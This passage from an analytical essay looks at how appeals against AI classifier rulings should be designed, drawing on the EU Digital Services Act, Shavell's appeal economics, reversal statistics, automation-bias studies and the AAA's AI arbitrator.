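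A different model can catch the original classifier's mistakes if it doesn't share them. Suppose the classifier has made 100 wrongful rulings. An unrelated model that repeats 20 of these mistakes would catch the other 80, while a closely related model that repeats 70 would catch only 30. Neither model can consider evidence missing from the file, such as a delivery record.

A person can telephone the supplier, ask whether a document is genuine, and notice when a reading stretches the words of a rule.

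Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions for free. According to the text published by Prighter, a platform must reverse an unjustified decision without undue delay and give the user a reasoned answer. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means". An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording allows staff to supervise the system without examining each complaint.

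Examining every complaint may be feasible. Very large platforms reported outcomes for 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. At five minutes each, examining them would take about 3.8 million hours, or roughly 4,200 people working full-time for six months. That is fewer than a third of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers.

An outside body has no reason to defend the original decision. Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two other services. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), its staff check whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. They can therefore catch a misreading or a factual mistake, but they don't rewrite a bad policy.

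An outside appeals body also depends on the operator to hand over the case file. Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and in 72% of them the platform had not handed over the content. In those cases the centre finds for the user by default. Its decisions don't bind the platforms, and it still lacks consistent data on whether they comply. If the retailers' association wanted an outside body, it would have to give that body access to case files and agree in advance to correct its register when the body reverses a ruling.

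### Deadlines

With a filing deadline, counterparties know when a ruling is final, and evidence comes in while people still have it. Under the DSA, users have at least six months to complain. A trader with empty shelves will file within days, so the deadline for deciding the appeal matters more than the deadline for filing it. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision. If exclusion costs an innocent trader 50 a day, as in the earlier example, that wait would cost 3,250.

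In 2025, American health insurers had to answer doctors' ordinary requests for advance approval of treatment within 14 or 15 days and urgent ones within 72 hours, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). A request generally counts as urgent if the ordinary wait could seriously endanger the patient's life or health. The association could similarly promise any shop about to run out of stock a decision within three days.

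A missed deadline also needs a consequence. Appeals Centre Europe may issue a default decision once a platform has kept it waiting for 30 days, but the platform doesn't have to act on it, and many users are left frustrated. The association controls its own register, so it could automatically suspend a ruling when its reviewers are late. This would give guilty traders a reason to overload the office with appeals, but they would gain less if the ruling were suspended until someone decides the appeal rather than cancelled.

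### Burden of proof

When the evidence is evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof loses. If the trader had to prove the ruling wrong, they would have to disprove a motive inferred from a six-hour gap between a message and a cancellation. The model's ruling is itself weak evidence of that motive, because many adverse rulings are wrong when violations are rare. The association should therefore have to prove the breach again on appeal.

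The trader can still have a duty to produce evidence that nobody else holds. If the trader has delivery records and refuses to show them, a reviewer may reasonably assume that they don't help the trader's case.

How strong the proof should be depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose again that a wrongful ruling does 100 units of harm and a missed violation does 25, and that the reviewer can't pass the case to anyone else. If *p* is the chance that the agent broke the rule, the expected harm is 100(1 − *p*) from upholding the ruling and 25*p* from reversing it. Upholding does less expected harm only when *p* is above 80%. A "more likely than not" standard would be right only if both mistakes were equally bad.

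### Whether the ruling applies in the meantime

The association can enforce a ruling at once, suspend it during the appeal, or apply part of it. With the earlier daily costs of 50 for excluding an innocent trader and 20 for letting a guilty one trade, suspension is better than immediate enforcement when 50*w* > 20(1 − *w*), where *w* is the chance that the ruling is wrongful. This holds when *w* is above about 29%.

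The US Supreme Court considered a similar choice in 1976 in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. A state agency had concluded from medical reports and a questionnaire that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and Eldridge's benefits stopped. Eldridge argued that the Constitution required a hearing beforehand. The Court held that the procedure the government owes someone depends on three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
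- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the additional safeguard

The Court ruled against Eldridge after comparing him on each factor with the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), who had won a right to a hearing before their payments stopped. The Court reasoned that welfare recipients may have nothing else to live on, whereas disability benefits don't depend on need. Anyone who won an appeal over disability benefits also got full back pay. Disability cases depended mainly on doctors' written reports, while welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was truthful. Hearings also cost money, and almost everyone would ask for one if payments continued until it took place.

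The decision shows how much depends on the first factor. The Court accepted that someone whose benefits were wrongly terminated could wait more than a year for a final decision. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

The case binds American governments, not trade associations, but its factors offer a workable way to match procedure to stakes. A safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the loss from a wrongful ruling multiplied by the reduction in the chance of one. Suppose a written review costs 4 and cuts the chance of error from 10% to 4%, and a hearing costs another 100 and cuts it further to 1%.

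| Effect of the ruling | Loss if wrongful | Gain from a written review | Further gain from a hearing | Worth providing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks one command | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Neither |
| Stops one purchase | 100 | 6 | 3 | Written review |
| Shuts the shop out of its market | 5,000 | 300 | 150 | Both |

In the shop's case, the first two factors point towards *Goldberg*. The association can't restore lost customers the way back pay restores lost benefits, and a dispute about motive may depend on whether someone is telling the truth. Together, these are a strong argument for having a person at least look quickly at the ruling before the boycott begins. The sample notice leaves a short gap before members can see the ruling. An appeal in that gap could delay publication until a person has reviewed the ruling, which is much easier than recalling a label from agents that have already acted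 on it.

### Appeals as a way to find mistakes

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explained why finding mistakes through appeals can cost less than making every initial decision more carefully. The losing party often knows something about whether the decision was wrong. If wronged parties appeal and others don't, the appeals body can concentrate on the cases that contain mistakes.

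Suppose a ruling costs a trader 1,000, and an appeal succeeds 80% of the time against a wrongful ruling but only 10% of the time against a correct one. An appeal is worth 800 on average to a wronged trader and 100 to a guilty one. Ignoring other costs, any filing fee between 100 and 800 would deter the guilty trader but not the wronged one.

A deposit *D* that the trader forfeits on losing has the same effect over a wider range. The wronged trader loses 20% of the time, so appealing is worthwhile if 800 > 0.2*D*, or *D* < 4,000. The guilty trader loses 90% of the time and stays away if 0.9*D* > 100, or *D* is above about 111. A deposit also falls mainly on the people it is meant to deter, since a deposit of 200 has an expected cost of 180 for a guilty trader and 40 for a wronged one.

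Now take 1,000 adverse rulings, of which 100 are wrongful:

| | No appeals | Free appeals, everyone files | Fee of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrongful rulings reversed | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct rulings reversed | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Mistakes left | 100 | 110 | 20 |
| Reversal rate | – | 17% | 80% |

Free appeals leave more mistakes than no appeals, because reviewers clear 90 guilty traders and only 80 innocent ones. They may still be worthwhile if a wrongful ruling does more harm than a missed violation. If it does four times as much, the total harm equals that of 400 missed violations without appeals, 170 with free appeals and 80 with the fee.

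Preparing an appeal also has a cost. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) gives the general condition that the cost of preparation plus the fee must be more than an appeal is worth to someone whose case was rightly decided, but less than it is worth to someone whose case was wrongly decided. If preparation alone cost 900, even wronged traders would not appeal, and the association would have to pay appellants a subsidy of between 100 and 800.

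All of this depends on traders knowing whether the ruling against them was wrong. Many will have a good idea, but the shop owner wasn't there when the agent decided and may have to infer its motive from logs, much as a reviewer would. The less a trader knows, the less their decision to appeal reveals about whether the ruling was wrong.

Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, challenged the assumption that appeal judges infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. If only wronged parties appealed, a judge who knew this could reverse every decision without reading the case, and then everyone would appeal. Shavell replied that judges don't reason this way, and that the civil procedure teachers he had asked would think it unseemly. A model that hears appeals has no such professional scruples, and if its developer trained it on past appeals that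 had mostly succeeded, it might well learn to favour the appellant.

Traders also ignore costs that fall on others. In an example in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010), Shavell supposes that a reversal is worth $250,000 and that an appeal costs $100,000, of which the appellant pays $40,000. The appellant will appeal if the chance of success is above 16%, but the appeal is worth its full cost only if that chance is above 40%.

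Shavell proposes offering a cheap preliminary review as well as a full appeal. If this review costs $20,000 and separates strong cases from weak ones, it is the better choice for cases with a chance of success between 23% and 69%. Stronger cases should go directly to a full appeal, and weaker ones should end. About three quarters of American appeals fail, so Shavell thinks many appellants would choose the preliminary review if they could.

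The prospect of an appeal can also improve the original decisions. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell argues that adjudicators decide more carefully to avoid provoking one. With a classifier, this incentive has to apply to whoever runs it, because the classifier itself has no career to protect. An association would have a reason to fix its classifier if it had to pay for each reversal. Otherwise, it might leave the mistakes for traders to find.

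### When agents can file for almost nothing

Even a free appeal used to cost the appellant an afternoon. If that time is worth 150 to the trader, a guilty trader won't spend it for an expected gain of 100, but a wronged trader will spend it for 800. The effort works as a hidden fee. Once an AI agent can draft and file an appeal for 1, both will appeal. In the example, the number of appeals rises from 100 to 1,000, and more than half of the reversals are mistakes. (This happens when agents file on their principals' behalf, whether or not they may also file for themselves.)

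Automatically suspending an exclusion during an appeal would weaken the filter further. If exclusion costs a trader 50 a day and an appeal takes 65 days, filing one is worth 3,250 even to a guilty trader who is certain to lose, so a fee of 200 won't deter them. If a reviewer takes a first look within two days and reinstates the exclusion in weak cases, the delay is worth only 100, which is less than the fee.

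Money can replace the lost effort, but a fixed fee deters small businesses more than large ones. Suppose the fee is 200. A wronged corner shop with 200 at stake has an expected gain of 160, so it won't appeal. A guilty chain with 10,000 at stake has an expected gain of 1,000, so it will. A deposit of 20% of the stakes would solve this. It comes to 40 for the shop and 2,000 for the chain, which is enough at either size to deter guilty traders but not wronged ones.

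Even a proportionate deposit may be too much for a trader who has already lost all income to a boycott. Others may forgo an appeal worth making because they can't afford to lose the deposit. The association could waive the deposit for poor traders, but then nothing would discourage the guilty ones from appealing.

Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, points out in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that dispute settlement bodies under Article 21 of the DSA must be free or nearly free for users. Hungary's body asks for a nominal filing fee, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Instead of charging, platforms may suspend people who repeatedly make clearly unfounded complaints. Maynard counted about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. This could be because YouTube receives unusually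 many unfounded complaints or because it is quick to treat losing a complaint as abuse. AI companies reserve a similar power. For example, OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* warns that misuse of the complaints process may lead to action against the user.

The association could instead give each member two free appeals a year and return an appeal to anyone who wins. This would work like a deposit that affects rich and poor members equally, as long as nobody could get more appeals by registering more shops.

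### How often appeals succeed

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). In the second half of 2025, the reversal rate was 39.1%, by Maynard's calculation from the platforms' own reports. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

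Outside bodies reverse platforms' decisions more often. The Commission puts their reversal rate at 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025. When Appeals Centre Europe could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% for posts that platforms had removed, 63% for posts they had left up and 35% for suspended accounts. Few cases reach an outside body. Maynard found about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

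Account bans at AI companies are closer to the rulings of a model classifier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company uses versions of its own model, Claude, to detect breaches of its usage policy. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. So about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. Some of these bans may not have come from a classifier, since Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries.

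Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals in the second half of 2024, so about 4% of appeals succeeded. These numbers have grown quickly, and the reversal rate has since more than doubled. Anthropic may be banning more people by mistake, its reviewers may have become more generous, or the people who appeal may have stronger cases.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, studied American health insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed in Medicare Advantage (private plans mostly for people over 65), 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace.

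In 2024, Affordable Care Act marketplace insurers refused to pay about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals for treatment that patients had already had, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Patients appealed about 263,000 of these refusals, or 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed refusals, although the figure calculated from its own counts is 63%. Either way, a little over a third of the appeals succeeded.

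| System | Appeals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| EU platforms, internal complaints, first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| EU platforms, internal complaints, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed cases, 2025–26 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Anthropic account bans, first half of 2026 | 398,000 | 11% |
| US marketplace claims, 2024 | 263,000 | 34–37% |
| US advance approval, Medicare Advantage, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
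| US advance approval, Medicaid managed care, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| US advance approval, marketplace, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People choose whether to appeal, so appealed cases are not a random sample of all rulings. The reversal rates on appeal, 11% for Anthropic's bans and 67% for Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals, therefore don't measure how often the original decisions were wrong. In the worked example, 10% of the adverse rulings were wrongful whether or not there was a fee to appeal, but the reversal rate was 17% with free appeals and 80% with a fee.

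Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the total. If every reversal was right, at least that many bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would be mistaken. The true number could be anywhere between these figures, or higher if many wrongly banned users didn't know how to appeal. It could be below 1.2 million if spammers tend to open new accounts instead of appealing. Only checking a random sample of bans would narrow the range.

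The choice of denominator alone can make a reversal rate look low or high. In *Mathews*, the parties quoted reversal rates for the same benefits programme that ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions. The Court called such figures relevant but not controlling. It was also cautious because people could submit new medical evidence at any stage. A reversal based on new evidence doesn't mean that the original decision was unreasonable on the file at the time. KFF makes the same point about refusals that insurers reverse after a doctor sends in a missing document. If the shop owner wins with delivery records that the classifier was never given, the association should count that as a gap in its evidence, not a misreading of rule 7.

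Default decisions distort the rate further. If Appeals Centre Europe counted its 7,378 defaults as reversals, its rate would rise from 59% to 88%. Maynard reports that outside bodies found against platforms in 85.5% of decided disputes, but that figure probably includes defaults too, so it reflects platforms' failure to send files more than the quality of their moderation.

The reversal rate also depends on who will look at the case next. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid and the marketplace have no such step. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this automatic review leads Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more closely, which fits Shavell's argument about incentives. Outside review can't be the whole explanation, because reversal rates within Medicare Advantage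 range from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene, and both insurers face the same review.

A low reversal rate is also inconclusive, because the rate would be zero whether the classifier made no mistakes or the appeals office rejected every appeal.

### Fair treatment apart from accuracy

The *Mathews* factors measure procedure by the mistakes it prevents and the money it costs. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that they leave out values such as dignity and equality. A trader may reasonably want a hearing even if it is unlikely to change the result.

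Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that American law should give individuals a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. They note that American proposals had concentrated on regulating systems in advance, and they want this right in addition. They classify forms of contestation along two axes. A law may set precise rules, such as an answer within five days, or a looser standard, such as a reasonable opportunity to respond. It may also provide only a procedure, or add substantive rights that define what counts as a bad decision. A trader with a right to a prompt reply but no agreed grounds for reversal could get a prompt refusal every time.

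Few people use an individual right to appeal, which is its main weakness. American patients appeal fewer than 1% of refused marketplace claims, and in a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. Diakopoulos notes that groups such as unions have more money and information for a challenge than individuals do, and can keep up pressure for longer. Caputo would have courts look at audits of a government agency's AI system, because one audit can support many decisions. But collective checks can't replace individual appeals, because an audit showing that a classifier is right 95% of the time doesn't help a trader whose case is in the other 5%.

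Abiri reviews research on procedural justice, which finds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they have had a say and a neutral authority has treated them with respect. Abiri concludes that AI decisions need a "credible second look". Experiments on appeals against automated decisions give mixed support. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether the applicant could contest it. The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

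Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) found no such benefit in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*. They tested several forms of appeal against a social media platform's moderation decision and compared them with no appeal. None of the designs made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy, made the system seem more accountable, or gave people a greater sense of control. The results may differ from the loan study's because people may expect less from a platform than from a bank.

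Perceived fairness is a poor test of an appeal. People who had not yet used a polite appeal form might like it even if it never changed a ruling, while a strict but accurate reviewer might annoy nearly everyone who lost. Designers can learn more from what participants wrote in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment. Besides disputing the decision, they objected to the platform's inconsistency, its use of automation and the very aim of moderating content. An appeals office that accepted only corrections of fact could not have addressed these broader objections.

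## Human review that can change the result

Suppose the appeals office gives the trader's case to a reviewer whose screen shows the label "forbidden", the classifier's reasons, and two buttons marked "confirm" and "change". The reviewer has sixty more cases to close that day and clicks "confirm". The reviewer has approved the ruling without deciding the case afresh, and EU law would probably still treat the ruling as fully automated.

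To review a ruling, a person needs:

- **Evidence.** The reviewer can open the official's message, the order history and the delivery records, and can ask the trader or the supplier for more.
- **Time.** The reviewer has long enough to read all this.
- **Competence.** The reviewer understands rule 7, the ordinary reasons for dropping a supplier, and the mistakes the classifier tends to make.
- **Authority.** The reviewer can change the ruling, and the association's register then changes too.
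- **No penalty for disagreeing.** Reversing the classifier doesn't cost the reviewer pay, promotion or an extra hour of paperwork.

The last condition is easy to break by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If the association's form requires a written justification only for reversals, it will probably get fewer reversals. Asking for a short reason for either decision removes the difference in effort.

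In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, a consultant's article on the Uber fine, Hennis (2026) suggests that reviewers should overrule the classifier often enough to prove that they can. That can't be a quota, because a very accurate classifier would give an honest reviewer few reasons to disagree. Hennis argues more convincingly that a company can't leave the review to its software supplier. The supplier's tests of the classifier don't show that anyone looked at this trader's file.

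### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with all five may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. On appeal, the main danger is an error of commission, in which the reviewer upholds a wrongful ruling.

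*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured such errors among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
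|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The table shows how much a wrong suggestion can sway people who are able to find the right answer. It doesn't measure how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI and were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which would be a poor record for a product.

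Errors in a language model's advice can also worsen people's judgment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no deliberate errors. Nobody worked without advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether either group would have done better alone.

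People also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians who had it must have failed to use much of its help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

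The size of automation bias depends on the reviewer and the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used crowdworkers or unfamiliar tasks. When experts did work like their own, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated tumour content in tissue samples, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the diagnostic threshold to agree with the AI. These revisions corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, which were about 7% of all assessments.

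A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that physicians weren't copying wholesale, but the test wasn't designed to show what they do when the chatbot is wrong.

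A retailers' association could fall at either end of this range, depending on who reviews its cases. A former buyer who spends an hour on the shop's file is in a similar position to the experts, while a temporary worker with a quota of sixty cases is closer to the crowdworkers. The kind of dispute also matters. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check independently, and an agent's motive is much harder to check than a delivery date.

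### When overrides lower accuracy

A reviewer who overrules a model doesn't necessarily improve its decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that tested job applicants and let managers overrule the results. Managers who overruled more results hired people who left sooner. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking details.

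Some field evidence supports the other side. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault had made some families' risk scores wrong. Call workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. They had other information about the families, just as a reviewer might have the trader's delivery records.

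Unlike these forecasts, a ruling concerns the past, so a reviewer may be able to find a document that settles it. Without one, an override may be little more than a different guess. The association therefore has a reason to let reviewers reverse a ruling whenever they can point to new evidence, a factual mistake or a misreading of the rule, and to ask for a second opinion when they only feel that the classifier was too harsh.

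In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much people could add to a model's answers. They asked more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini questions on knowledge, long documents and deception. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%. The model was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy far more. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

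These people were recruited online and had no special training. Experts with extra evidence would probably have added more, though they would have less to add to a stronger model than GPT-5-mini. People came closest to the model on some of the deception tests. On one, Hidden Agenda, they scored 83.3% and the model scored 81.7%, a difference of one question in 60.

### Green's critique of human oversight

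Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell which is which. Green argues that requiring oversight therefore gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed system, point to the employee who checks it, and blame that employee when the system fails.

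Before an algorithm goes into use, Green would require agencies to justify using one at all and to show by testing that any proposed oversight works. The public could examine both claims. For the retailers' association, this would mean testing its reviewers on cases with known answers before relying on them to catch the classifier's mistakes.

The experiments above support Green's first step, although less strongly for experts doing their normal work. The second step, a claim about how institutions behave, is harder to test because nobody can observe how many flawed systems agencies would have abandoned if they had been unable to promise a human check. It is at least a plausible account of the association's incentives, since adding the sentence "A person reviews every appeal" to a website costs much less than improving a classifier.

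### Why a person might still have to decide

The main reply to Green is that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Another is that someone must be entitled to make the decision and must be accountable for it.

A Quebec court applied this idea in April 2026 in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an arbitrator had dismissed a medical clinic's claim for 1,225,000 Canadian dollars because it came too late. An AI tool had made up every legal authority in his reasons. The arbitrator said he had written the award himself and asked the tool only to add authorities, which he didn't check. The court concluded that he had improperly delegated the decision, annulled the award and ordered the parties to appoint someone else.

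The court rejected a separate challenge to the award because an error of law is not a ground for annulment, and it did not find that the clinic should have won. Barry Sookman (2026) traces the ruling to the principle that whoever decides a case must hear it, since parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that arbitrator's own decision. In France, only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator, so even a perfectly accurate model would not qualify.

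Such rules show what the law requires of some decision-makers, but they aren't evidence that people decide better. In Quebec, the arbitrator failed to notice that five sources did not exist. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions an American case in which neither a lawyer nor the trial judge noticed invented citations, and the judge's order relied on them.

Another argument for human review is legitimacy. Abiri points out that people ask what right someone has to exercise power over them, as well as whether the results are good. But Abiri thinks a company's court-like procedures, such as appeals, can justify how it applies its rules but not why it should be making rules for everyone. The experimental support is also thin, since human oversight did not detectably improve perceived fairness in Yurrita and colleagues' loan experiment.

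Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer with ten seconds per case and no access to the evidence is in that position. So a reviewer who is there for accountability needs real control over the ruling, which signing off on the classifier's decision doesn't provide.

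### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, has built a procedure in which an AI arbitrator drafts the decision and a person issues it. The AAA announced it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both parties have to agree to use it. The developers trained the AI arbitrator on past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts.

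The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them. Each party can correct the summaries, which makes the arbitrator less likely to start from a garbled version of the case. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

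On paper, the arbitrator's authority is complete. The arbitrator also comes from the AAA's own roster and must be impartial, and the AAA will replace an arbitrator to whom a party objects on grounds such as bias. Other features could encourage quick approval:

- The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback.
- The arbitrator may consider only what the parties submitted.
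- The fee for a claim is a flat $2,500, which covers both the AAA's costs and the arbitrator's pay. If the arbitrator's share is fixed as well, rewriting a draft means more work for the same money.
- The arbitrator reads the AI's analysis before making a decision, so it can influence the arbitrator's own view.

The parties never see the AI's draft or its analysis of the main issues, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. They therefore can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. After the award, a party can ask only for corrections to clerical, typographical and calculation errors, so under these rules no one reviews the merits after the arbitrator does.

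It is too early to say how well this works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. It also reports that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) was expected to add other kinds of dispute later in the year, though the February rules already cover any two-party dispute on the AAA's platform. In June, the AAA's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* stressed that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the award, but it did not say how many awards had been issued or how often arbitrators had changed a draft.

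The claimed savings need similar caution. The AAA reports on its website "early results" of cases resolved 20–25% faster and at least 35% more cheaply. It had announced much the same savings before it had any awards to measure, so the earlier figures can't have come from completed live cases. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes a different AAA estimate, a reduction from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, or 40–50%.

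According to slides by Didia (2026), in *Practical Exposure to AI*, the AAA tested the system on completed cases, reviews arbitrators' edits, and aims for parity with people. Past awards are a reasonable benchmark, although a system that matches them perfectly will also repeat their mistakes. The edits would be more informative, because if arbitrators substantially rewrote one draft in five, the parties would have good reason to believe that arbitrators were reading the drafts.

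### Designs that help reviewers

One simple change is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and related designs, known as cognitive forcing, with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away, but they didn't eliminate it. People also liked them less than designs that took less effort (*Usable Is Not Enough*, 2026). Deciding first has limits, since the experts in the tissue experiment gave their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 right answers.

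On appeal, the reviewer will learn of the ruling from the trader's letter, but the association can withhold the classifier's reasoning until the reviewer has read the evidence and written a provisional view. The association would then also have a record of when reviewers changed their minds, and in which direction.

How the evidence is presented matters at least as much. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers with one of three aids: the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as well. They were also quick with the explanation, but they trusted the AI too much and made more mistakes. A reviewer of the shop's case would therefore do better with the delivery log and the official's message side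 by side than with a well-written paragraph about suspicious timing.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on this principle in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The assistant makes a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the relevant passage in the court file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Errors fell most, by up to 62%, on requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents.

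This is the best evidence here that AI assistance can improve legal review. But the students had more time than court staff do, and a reviewer in a hurry might accept the recommendations without opening the highlighted passages. Most of the requirements were also about whether a document contained something, which is easier to check than why an agent acted.

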